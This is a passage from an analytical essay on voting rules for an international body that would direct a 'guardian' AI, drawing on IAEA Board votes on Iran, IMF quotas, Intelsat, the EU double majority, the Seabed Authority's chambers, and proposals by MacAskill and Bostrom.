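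The members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but the change takes effect only if two-thirds of all members formally accept it. By 2025, according to Mayhew, 68 states had accepted and 120 were needed. The target had risen from 96 in 2007 because new states joined. The members also have to approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every state to a region, so they would have to agree on where Israel belongs. A guardian's founders should assume that the first distribution of seats might last for decades.

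Every governor has one vote, and none has a veto. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two-thirds of the votes cast to set the budget, appoint the Director General, reopen a question within four months of deciding it, or change the rules themselves. Almost everything else takes a simple majority. Abstentions don't count, and a tie defeats the proposal. The Board can find that a state has broken its nuclear commitments by a simple majority, which is less than it needs to appoint the Director General.

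The governors try to avoid voting. Diplomats in Vienna call their habit of negotiating until nobody objects the "Vienna Spirit". According to the Finnish nuclear diplomat Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, this habit extends even to the budget, but members have increasingly challenged it in recent years, so votes are becoming more common.

### The votes on Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

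The Board first found a state in *non-compliance*, meaning in breach of its agreement to let the agency check its nuclear material, on 18 July 1991. The state was Iraq, which had just lost the Gulf War, and the Security Council had already ordered inspections there. A year later Romania's new government reported its predecessor's secret experiments. The Board held no vote on that case and sent it to the Council "for information purposes", as UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) recounts. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute, and the study's author, Olli Heinonen, once ran the IAEA's inspections.)

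Later cases were more divisive.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea in breach, reported to Council | 28 | 2 | 4 | China, Libya |
| February 2003 | North Korea in further breach, reported | 31 | 0 | 2 | None |
| September 2005 | Iran in breach | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006 | Iran reported | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
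| June 2011 | Syria in breach, reported | 17 | 6 | 11 | Russia, China and four others |
| June 2025 | Iran in breach again | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
| June 2026 | Finding on Iran repeated | 21 | 3 | 10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| September 2026 | Iran reported again | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger |

JURIST's *UN nuclear watchdog declares Iran in "non-compliance" with NPT* (2005) reported that Russia and China abstained on Iran that year. They voted to report Iran in 2006, and by 2025 they were voting against. Neither their abstentions nor their opposition stopped the IAEA Board from acting. In June 2024 it censured Iran by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, and only Russia and China voted against, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*.

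The rule on abstentions matters more than the size of the required majority. All eight decisions would have passed if the Board had needed two-thirds of the votes cast. If it had needed two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the two North Korean decisions and the February 2006 decision would have passed. The September 2026 decision would have failed by one vote. The Board declared Syria in breach with the support of fewer than half its members.

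Iran's government makes a similar point, with some exaggeration. In November 2025, a resolution on access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites passed by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry called this a rejection by about half the members, according to Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures*. That counts every abstention as a no, and the resolution would still have passed by 19 to 15. Of the eight decisions in the table, only the one on Syria would have failed if counted this way, on a tie of 17 to 17.

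The Board adopted its latest finding on 12 June 2025, according to its June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In that resolution, the Board repeated the finding and regretted that Iran had done nothing about it for a year. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) incorrectly dates the finding to June 2026.

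The Board therefore took 15 months to report a breach after finding it, although under the Statute it "shall" report breaches. Iran's inspection agreement follows a model text under which the Board "may" report them, and UNIDIR concludes that in practice the Board has discretion. The Board held off reporting at five meetings in a row. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the September resolution defended the delay as a chance for Iran to change course but admitted that it hadn't worked.

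### Why the Board can do without a veto

In September, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China on the losing side, for a resolution telling the Director General to send Iran's file to the Security Council. Both countries have vetoes there, so they could still block new UN measures against Iran. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, therefore called concrete action unlikely. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned the year before, by a different route.

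The Board can cut off the agency's own technical help and ask for its equipment back, but the IAEA has "neither the authority nor the means" to physically stop a state from misusing nuclear material, according to UNIDIR. It reports its findings, and others decide whether to act. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, when Russia and China were in favour, but did nothing about Syria in 2011, when both were opposed. The size of the Board's majority had little effect on these outcomes. Great powers probably tolerate equal votes on the Board because the decision to act is made elsewhere, though this is an inference from their behaviour, not their statements.

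If the Board's finding triggered action by a guardian AI, Russia and China would lose their second chance to block it and would have to win the vote on the Board itself. They might demand a veto there, refuse to join, or spend years fighting over which states get seats. The Board would then be unlikely to keep its simple-majority rule.

Governments would also put pressure on the inspectors. A finding of non-compliance normally starts with a report by the Director General, and its wording is already delicate. The 2003 reports on Iran used the phrase "failures to report" and left the Board to decide whether to use the word "non-compliance". If a particular word could trigger an attack, governments would try much harder to influence whoever chose it.

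A third of the Board abstained on Iran in 2005 and again in 2025. Abstaining is easy when the resolution only refers the case to the UN Security Council. If a yes vote led to force, some of those governments would presumably vote no. So would some current supporters, because they could no longer back a finding just to keep up diplomatic pressure. The Board might then fail to acknowledge real breaches because members feared the consequences. On the other hand, waiting 15 months would be far too long for a fast-moving threat.

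The obvious remedy is a separate vote on the use of force, under a stricter rule than the one-state, one-vote rule that decides whether a danger exists. This protects the finding from some of the pressure, but a state with its own forces can attack without waiting for the second vote. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board's finding, without the Board's authorization. A guardian that prevents wars would have to stop such attacks, even by states that were right about the facts.

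### An "IAEA for superintelligence"

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. A few weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

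OpenAI's list includes two kinds of power. Inspecting, auditing and testing are close to what the IAEA does now, but restricting deployment means giving an order that somebody has to enforce. OpenAI proposed no voting rule for either. The IAEA Board's record is decent evidence that equal votes and a simple majority can work for inspections, because Russia and China have not been able to block its findings in more than 30 years of disputes. It is almost no evidence about how those rules would work in a body that gives orders to an enforcer, because the Board has never had an enforcer.

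Copying the Board's seats would also be awkward. The United States and China clearly lead in AI, but choosing the next eight "most advanced" countries would restart the argument about formulas. The regional rule would give a seat to the leading country in every region, including regions that build no frontier models. That might be good, since those countries would also live under the guardian, but they'd need their own technical staff to judge what the inspectors told them.

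The Board's calendar is another problem. It has five regular meetings a year, and its rules call for 72 hours' notice of any others, though the chair can waive this in exceptional cases. An AI agency could meet online within the hour, but it is much less certain that 35 governments could send their delegates instructions that quickly.

The same OpenAI post argues that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems. Giving each state one vote is a poor way to do that if states with 3.4% of the world's people can outvote the rest. It also gives no voice to people whose governments don't represent them.

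### What a vote costs

A state can also trade its vote for something it wants from another state. India's support for the 2005 finding against Iran surprised many people, and observers linked it to India's new relationship with the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*. The two countries had announced a nuclear cooperation deal that July. Before the next vote, the US ambassador, David Mulford, said publicly that the deal could fail in Congress if India didn't vote against Iran, and India then voted to report Iran.

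One such case proves little, since India may have had its own reasons. The ten elected seats on the Security Council provide better evidence. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) compares the aid developing countries received between 1946 and 2001 while they sat on the Council with what they received in other years. The seats rotate, so a country can gain or lose one without becoming richer or poorer.

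US aid to a country rose by 59% during its term on the UN Security Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million a year more from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years when the Council was unusually prominent, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by its coverage in the *New York Times*, the increases were $45 million and $8 million. Aid rose around the time of the election and fell soon after the term ended. If donors had simply been rewarding countries that were becoming more important, the increase should have lasted longer.

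Loans show a similar pattern. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. After allowing for economic and political differences, they found that elected Council members were more likely than other countries to be in a lending programme of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose largest shareholder is the United States. They also found signs that Council members' loans came with fewer conditions. In a later study of 314 IMF loan arrangements between 1992 and 2008, they put the difference at about 30%.

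Neither line of research documents a case of a government changing its vote for money. Some of the aid may have rewarded votes that a country would have cast anyway, or bought general goodwill. But it's hard to explain why the extra money follows the seat so closely unless the donors wanted something from the country holding it.

The Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 would have failed in an 11–11 tie if eight of its 19 supporters had switched sides. As a rough estimate, buying eight votes at $45 million each would cost $360 million, which is very little for a state that wants to protect a weapons programme. The real price would have been far higher, because many of the 19 were US allies that no aid package could have moved. With a guardian, sellers would also know that their votes were worth more, and rival buyers would bid against each other.

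Equal votes make bribery more attractive because a very poor state's vote counts as much as a rich one's, so a buyer can start with the cheapest. A member that owes the IAEA two years' dues normally loses its vote, as happened to one Board member in both June and September 2026, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A richer ally could pay the debt, which may be a cheap way to restore the vote.

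Secret ballots would make it harder for buyers to check that they got the votes they paid for. The Board uses them for elections but votes on resolutions by show of hands, and even after closed meetings diplomats tell reporters who opposed what. A serious drawback of secrecy is that citizens could not find out whether their own government had voted to send the guardian against someone.

### More states, more votes

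A country can also try to create votes by having its parts admitted as separate members. During the negotiations over the UN in 1944, the Soviet Union asked for a seat for each of its 16 republics. Franklin Roosevelt answered that the United States would then want 48, one for every American state. They settled on two extra Soviet seats, for Ukraine and Byelorussia, and Moscow controlled both seats until the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991. If the United States joined a guardian's assembly today as 50 separate states, it would have 50 of 242 votes.

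States also lose votes under this rule when they unite. Egypt and Syria went from two UN seats to one when they merged in 1958 and got the second back when they separated in 1961. Tanganyika and Zanzibar gave up a seat when they formed Tanzania, as did the two Germanies and the two Yemens when they unified in 1990. None of them seems to have minded much, but states may be less willing to give up a vote that helps control a guardian AI.

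Recruiting existing states is easier than creating new ones. In the International Whaling Commission, where every member has one vote, landlocked Mongolia and Mali joined in the early 2000s and sided with Japan, a major aid donor. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a symbolic declaration by 33 votes to 32. Japan denied buying support. Japan wanted to end the ban on commercial whaling, but that required three-quarters of the votes, and the new members did not bring enough.

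A high threshold gives less protection if admitting members is easy. At the IAEA, a new member needs the Board's recommendation and the General Conference's approval, both by simple majority. Suppose a guardian's council of nine copied this rule but required two-thirds to authorise force. A bloc of five could not order an attack, but it could admit three friendly states and then have eight of 12 votes, exactly two-thirds. Admission should therefore need at least as large a majority as the most dangerous decision the council can take.

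That would stop the bloc of five, but it would also let a few members shut out states that became independent for good reasons, or keep a rival out for decades. Votes based on population would remove the incentive for countries to split, because splitting a country doesn't increase its total population.

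## Votes weighted by population, money or power

Giving states votes in proportion to their population would stop small states from outvoting states with most of the world's people, but it would let India and China together block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. The UN estimates that the two countries have about 35% of the world's people. The United States would have about 4% of the votes and would probably refuse to join.

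An international body can also weight votes by money or power. The IMF gives the most votes to the members that contribute the most money. One recent plan for an international AI project gives a majority of votes to the country that leads in AI. Weighting by population favours the people a guardian would rule, while weighting by money or power favours those who pay for it or could build it alone.

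### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed that a state's voting power in the UN General Assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population, as *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* recounts. A state with a hundred times as many people as another would then have ten times as much voting power.

The argument starts from the fact that citizens don't vote in the council themselves. They influence their own government, which then casts all of the state's votes the same way. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, retrace the derivation. Suppose a state has an odd number of voters, *N*, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do. One voter decides the result only if the others split evenly. If there are 2*j* others, the chance of that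 is

(2*j*)! / (*j*!)² × (1/2)^(2*j*)

With three voters, for example, the other two split evenly half the time. For large numbers, a standard approximation for factorials reduces the formula to 1/√(π*j*). Since *N* is about twice *j*, this is roughly

√(2/(π*N*))

In an electorate of 101, each voter has about an 8% chance of deciding the result. Making the electorate a hundred times larger reduces that chance only tenfold, to about 0.8%.

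A citizen's influence on the council is this chance multiplied by the chance that the state's vote decides the council's result. The first factor is proportional to 1/√*N*, so the second must be proportional to √*N* for citizens of every state to have equal influence.

A state of 1.44 billion people, about the size of India or China, has 3,600 times the population of a state of 400,000, about the size of Iceland. If everyone is a voter, a citizen has about one chance in 48,000 of deciding the national result in the large state and one in 790 in the small one, a difference of only 60 to 1. For citizens of both states to have equal influence, the large state should therefore have 60 times the voting power of the small one. Power in proportion to population would give each citizen of the large state 60 times the influence of a citizen of the small one, and equal power for the two states would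 give the small state's citizens the same advantage.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an example of the problem with counting a country's whole population as agreeing with its minister. In it, 30 million Italians favour a proposal and 29 million oppose it, while all 43 million Spaniards are against. Italy's minister votes yes, so the council counts all 59 million Italians in favour. With Malta's help, the proposal passes even though 30 million people support it and 72 million oppose it.

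The rule concerns voting power, which also depends on the required majority, so giving states votes in proportion to √*N* doesn't automatically give them power in that proportion. For a body of *M* states, Życzkowski and Słomczyński find that power matches votes most closely at a threshold of about 1/2 + 1/√(π*M*). This is 54% for the UN's 193 members and 69% for a council of nine. The formula only makes power match votes, so a governing body can't use it to decide how to balance missed threats against wrongful actions.

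Under Penrose's rule, India and China would together have about 9% of the votes in a council of all UN members, and the United States about 2%. The rule also brings back an incentive for countries to split, which plain population weights remove. A country that divided into four equal parts would double its total votes, because each part would have half as many votes as the original.

### When people in a state think alike

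The derivation treats each person's vote as an independent coin toss. But people in the same country watch the same news, share a history and often follow the same parties, so their votes are not independent.

In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch calls a set of weights fair if the council's result is as close as possible to that of a popular vote across all the states. Each state's fair weight is then proportional to its expected margin, the average number of citizens by which the winning side outnumbers the losing side. If citizens vote independently, the margin averages about 30,000 in the state of 1.44 billion and 500 in the state of 400,000, which is again a ratio of 60 to 1.

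However, a margin of 30,000 among 1.44 billion people is implausibly small. If a shared belief makes everyone in each state just 51% likely to take one side, the expected margins become about 29 million in the larger state and 8,000 in the smaller, and the ratio returns to 3,600 to 1. Even this slight tendency to think alike restores plain proportionality. Weights between the two rules are fair only if the shared belief grows weaker in larger states.

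Real elections support the objection. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used American and European election data to test how often a single vote could be decisive. They found that this chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root, because large electorates produce fewer close results than coin-tossing would. They concluded that proportional weights are "basically fair". *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2015) models choices along a scale instead of yes-or-no votes. It finds that square-root weights are right when voters are independent, but that proportional weights quickly become fairer as states disagree with one another.

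Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that nobody has a good model of how opinions within each state will be linked in future, so a lasting rule should assume no links. That is a reasonable defence for a body that votes on fishing quotas or product standards, where opinions may divide differently each time. It is much weaker for a body that directs a guardian, because Indians would not split almost evenly on whether to use the guardian against India.

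"Fair" also has more than one meaning. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, cites a result by Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens about states whose citizens all want the same thing. Such states need votes in proportion to population if the aim is to give people the greatest total benefit, but equal votes if the aim is to give each person the same expected benefit, because people in big states would otherwise get their way more often. Equal votes for states are therefore easier to defend when nations are united and opposed to each other than when opinion is divided within them.

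On balance, plain proportionality looks fairer to people than Penrose's rule. But both rules assume that governments vote as most of their citizens wish. When a government ignores its citizens, counting them gives it more votes without giving them a say. Population weights would also reward a state for having a fast-growing population or for getting copied digital minds counted as citizens.

### Votes for money at the IMF

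Each of the IMF's 191 members has a *quota*, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. Every member also gets the same small number of basic votes. To help judge how large quotas should be, members use a formula that weights national output at 50%, openness to the world economy at 30%, economic variability at 15% and currency reserves at 5%.

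The IMF's Board of Governors usually decides by simple majority, but some important matters need 85% of the votes, so members with more than 15% between them can block a decision. The United States, with 16.49%, is the only member that can do this alone. Germany, France, Britain and Italy can do it together, with 16.4%. Brazil, Russia, India and China together have only 13.5% and would need more allies, such as Indonesia and Iran.

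Petróczy measured each member's voting power on the Banzhaf index, at thresholds from 50% to 87%.

| Member | Share of votes | Share of voting power at 50% | Share of voting power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Under simple majority, the United States has much more power than its votes suggest, because the other votes are scattered among many members. In an extreme example from Petróczy, one member has 20% of the votes and 200 small members share the rest equally. The big member's Banzhaf index is almost 98%, because small members who vote independently nearly always split so evenly that the big one decides. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same member only about 25%. Since real states form blocs, the 98% is an upper extreme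 rather than a forecast.

The United States can block a decision more easily than Japan can, but the last column doesn't show this. When a proposal needs 85%, most coalitions that reach that threshold barely do so, and would fall short if they lost any large member. The index therefore gives the largest members similar scores. It doesn't measure the power that matters most to Washington, which is to stop a proposal that everyone else supports.

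Petróczy found that voting power matches vote shares most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, but only 26% of possible coalitions can pass a proposal, compared with about half under simple majority. This finding could help the founders of a guardian's governing body, who may find it easier to agree on a threshold than to reopen an argument about weights.

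The IMF's voting weights change slowly. In 2010 its governors agreed to move about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. In 2023 they agreed to raise every quota by half, which left the shares almost unchanged. China still has about 6% of the votes, though it produces about 17% of the world's output. Changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, so the United States can block any change that would end its veto.

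Weighting votes by money makes some sense in a fund, because the members that lend most would lose most if borrowers didn't repay. With a guardian, a state's contribution would be a poor measure of what it could lose. A poor state that contributes nothing could still lose its army or its government to a mistaken order, while the largest contributor might be the member least likely to become a target.

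### Intelsat's majority with a supplement

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites, based votes on expected use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders measured this by long-distance telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

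The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) initially gave the United States 61 of the 100 votes on the governing committee. The committee was supposed to seek unanimity, but if that failed, a simple majority could decide most matters, so the United States could decide them alone.

Decisions on fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States therefore needed 12.5 votes from other members, who had only 39 between them and could pass nothing without it. Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the United States had to win over at least one European member.

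If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the supplement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for certain decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite. The United States could then get the votes it needed from Canada, Australia and Japan, so a united Europe could delay these decisions for two months but not prevent them.

The agreement also protected the American majority against new members. Later entrants could together hold no more than 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the US share could never fall below about half.

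In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The United States may have listened to its partners, or they may have seen no point in opposing it. The arrangement achieved its purpose, as Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage four years later. The partners had also obtained a promise to renegotiate, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40%.

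Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will accept a limited check on a technology it leads, and that allies will join on unequal terms. But an ally that lost a vote about satellites risked only some money and worse telephone service. A supplement that shrinks after 60 days would also suit a guardian badly. Two months is far too long to wait during an attack, and in a vote on changing the mandate, the shrinking supplement would reward the largest member for refusing to compromise.

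### MacAskill's majority for the United States

MacAskill's January 2026 plan, written for Forethought, adapts the Intelsat model to an international AGI project. The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making computer chips. Votes would be weighted by ownership shares in the project.

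The United States gets 52% of the equity and the eight other founders share 15%. Another 10% is for all countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Half of that is divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can make them alone. The other members have zero voting power on these decisions because they cannot outvote it even together.

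Major decisions, such as when to deploy the AI, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If all the equity votes, the others have 48% between them and cannot pass anything without the United States. The United States can therefore veto any major decision, though it can't make one alone.

The rest of the world has no such veto, even collectively. The nine founders have 67% of the equity, just above two-thirds. Everyone else could hold at most 33%, a third of a percentage point too little to block a proposal that all the founders support.

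These calculations assume that all shares carry votes, but the plan gives no votes to shares owned by companies. It is also unclear whether countries that hold shares only because they are in good standing can vote, which would affect the US share of the votes.

| Equity that votes | Total | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 52% | No |
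| All except the 23% for sale | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 67% | 78% | Yes |

The second row would apply at the start, before the project had sold any shares to outsiders, or later if companies and individuals bought all of those shares. In the second and third rows, the two-thirds requirement no longer restrains the United States. The only check left is the founders' count, under which the United States needs the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a major decision.

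That check is missing from the draft treaty in the plan's appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, if only the founders' equity were voted, the United States could change the AI's constitution or amend the treaty by itself. This is probably an oversight, since the main text states the condition clearly and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. A treaty could also prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it is voted.

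MacAskill gives two reasons for the American majority. First, the United States would not join without it. The country leads in AI, and the most likely alternative is that it builds AGI alone, with no foreign check. Second, one government can decide faster than nine. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions, which should secure most of the benefits of an international project.

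The first reason is serious, but it doesn't clearly justify 52%. The United States belongs to the IMF with less than 17% of the votes, and it stayed in Intelsat with a cap of 40%, so it might accept 49% of a guardian's votes. It would then need only one small ally to pass an ordinary decision, yet no single government could give the guardian orders. But the United States also has a veto in the IMF, and neither the IMF nor Intelsat could disarm anyone, so it might reasonably want more control over a body that could.

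Letting one government decide alone may be faster, but it reduces accuracy. In the earlier example of five governments that were each right 80% of the time, a council that needed three votes acted on 94% of real threats and 6% of false ones. One of those governments deciding alone would act on 80% of real threats and 20% of false ones. The United States may be a better judge than most governments, but it would have to be right about 94% of the time to match that council.

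MacAskill's list of major decisions would cover some uses of a guardian, because it includes deployment and the enforcement of the project's agreements. But the United States alone would make any decision not on the list. It might also decide what counts as major, because the plan doesn't assign that power to anyone. For a guardian, the list would also need to include choosing targets, extending an operation and settling disputes about the list itself.

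The plan's nine founders also have only about 9% of the world's people. India, with 18%, would receive about 1% of the equity for being in good standing and would have to buy any more. MacAskill concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. That defence is fairly good if the realistic alternative is an American project without partners. It would be less persuasive to the other 91% of people, who could not resist the guardian and would have had no part in choosing its rules.

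As with Intelsat, the arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Under the draft treaty, a permanent one is due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States made its concessions on Intelsat in the 1970s, after other countries had begun to catch up. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, the United States may be less willing to give up influence if its lead in AI grows. A country that already directed a working guardian would have even less reason to do so.

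### Votes for shareholders

Votes can be spread through share ownership as well as treaties. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies and letting people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country.

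Bostrom thinks wide ownership would give powerful people everywhere a reason to protect the arrangement. The arrangement would also use existing property law, so it could start sooner than a new treaty organisation. Individuals could buy votes in Bostrom's companies directly, whereas Intelsat's members were governments and their telephone agencies.

The rich could buy most of the votes, since the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth. Bostrom answers this objection by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Control of a project by the United States alone would have one of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say, because 96% of humanity would have no say. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have very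 little influence but expects them to have even less under most realistic alternatives. Charities or governments could also buy shares on their behalf.

The comparison measures ownership, but shares in Bostrom's companies might not all carry the same number of votes. In one illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest were Class A, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes, as well as profits, should ideally be spread widely, but the basic design does not guarantee that votes will be.

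For a guardian, the larger difficulty is that shares are meant to be bought and sold. Paying for another government's support would be bribery under one state, one vote, but buying its shares in a company would be an investment. Three countries that each reached the 20% limit could together control an ordinary majority, and the profits from AGI would help the early winners buy more shares. A government might also get around the limit by buying through friendly companies or citizens abroad.

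Bostrom designed the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence and expects that different institutions may be needed afterwards. The model also lets the host government block products or shut down development. As host of a guardian, the United States could use that power to overrule the shareholders whenever it thought the matter important enough. If it gave the power up, investors would direct a force that no government could resist.

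## Requiring several majorities at once

A double majority combines equal votes for states with votes by population, so a proposal passes only if it looks fair by both standards.

Each extra count gives some group another way to stop a proposal, so fewer proposals pass. In the council of nine, again, one state might have 44% of the people and the others 7% each. The members can vote for or against a proposal in 512 combinations. If any five votes are enough, half of the combinations pass it. If the supporters must also have more than half of the people, only 164 combinations (32%) pass it, because the big state can now stop anything that the other eight don't all support. If the supporters must also pay more than half of the budget, and one of the smaller states pays 44% of it while every other state pays 7%, only 101 combinations (20%) pass it.

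### The European Union's double majority

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, uses a double majority for about 80% of EU legislation. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the states (15 of them) must vote in favour, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's people. The threshold for states rises to 72% (20 states) if the proposal comes from neither the European Commission (the EU's executive) nor the EU's foreign policy chief. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

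Under the usual thresholds, any 13 states can block a proposal, and the 13 least populous have only about 10% of the EU's people. A smaller group can also block it if the group includes at least four states and has more than 35% of the people. The four-state minimum makes it harder for large states to block laws, as Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain. Without it, Germany, France and Italy could stop any law by themselves, because they have about 47% of the people.

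The EU shows that sovereign states will accept binding votes under a double majority. But its members still require unanimity on taxes and security, as Forethought notes, and almost all of a guardian AI's work would concern security.

### The same rule for 193 states

In the UN, 55% of the 193 members is 107 states. The world had about 8.3 billion people in April 2026, including 1.48 billion in India and 1.41 billion in China (Fadhlurrahman, 2026, *10 Most Populous Countries in the World (April 27, 2026)*). Together, the two countries have 34.8% of the world's population, about 15 million people short of the number needed to block a proposal on population.

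That gap is smaller than the rounding in the figures. On the UN's estimates for 2023, the pair had 35.4% and would have passed the threshold. They would also pass it today if China's total included the roughly 31 million people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. A dispute over a census or Taiwan's status could therefore become a dispute over who controls the guardian.

The four-state clause removes this problem, because two states could never block a proposal by themselves. The table assumes that every other member votes in favour.

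| States voting against | Share of the world's people | Without the four-state clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and China | 34.8% | Passes, barely | Passes |
| India, China and the United States | 39% | Fails | Passes |
| India, China, the United States and Tuvalu | 39% | Fails | Fails |
| The 87 least populous members | 2.4% | Fails | Fails |

Tuvalu's vote makes the difference between the second and third rows. Four states are 15% of the EU's members but only 2% of the UN's, so large countries would have little trouble finding the extra vote. Keeping the EU's proportion would require 29 states to block a proposal, so the 28 most populous countries, with about three-quarters of humanity, could all vote against it and still lose. Even a ten-state clause would let the rest of the world overrule the nine most populous countries, which have more than half of the world's people.

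The double majority fixes the worst fault of equal votes. States with 3.4% of the world's people could no longer pass anything, and a successful proposal would always have the support of states with at least 61%. The rule would do much less for rich countries. If the Group of 77 and China voted together, they could meet both thresholds by themselves and direct the guardian over the objections of every country in North America and Western Europe. Those countries would probably want protection that doesn't depend on their population.

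### Chambers at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, protects minorities by grouping states according to their interests. Its Council has 36 members with one vote each, who first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any one group, or *chamber*, can still block it.

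| Chamber | Members | Votes that block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Leading investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states | Varies | About 11, by a US estimate |

A Council member outside all four chambers can help block a decision only by joining 12 others to defeat the two-thirds majority. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, expected developing countries to hold between 22 and 25 of the 36 seats. Without the chambers, they might have been able to outvote everyone else, since a two-thirds majority is 24 votes.

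A few matters, including new mining rules and amendments, need consensus, so one formal objection stops them. In July 2026, the Council delayed its rules for commercial mining, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority has existed since 1994 and still has no such rules. The consensus rule is probably not the only cause, because governments also disagree about how much harm mining would do.

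For mining applications, chamber majorities are needed to reject a plan rather than to approve it. Once the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, it goes ahead after 60 days unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two investors or two consumers can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members oppose. This rule was meant to reassure companies that sound applications would not be rejected for political reasons. If the same rule applied to a guardian's operations, two members of one chamber could defeat an appeal from a state under attack and let the attack continue.

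### The 1994 bargain and why the United States stayed out

The chambers came out of a renegotiation of the mining provisions in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Governments completed the convention in 1982, but Ronald Reagan refused to sign it because of those provisions, which included compulsory transfers of technology. The text also provided for a later conference that could have changed the mining system by a three-quarters majority. Britain and other industrial countries had objections too.

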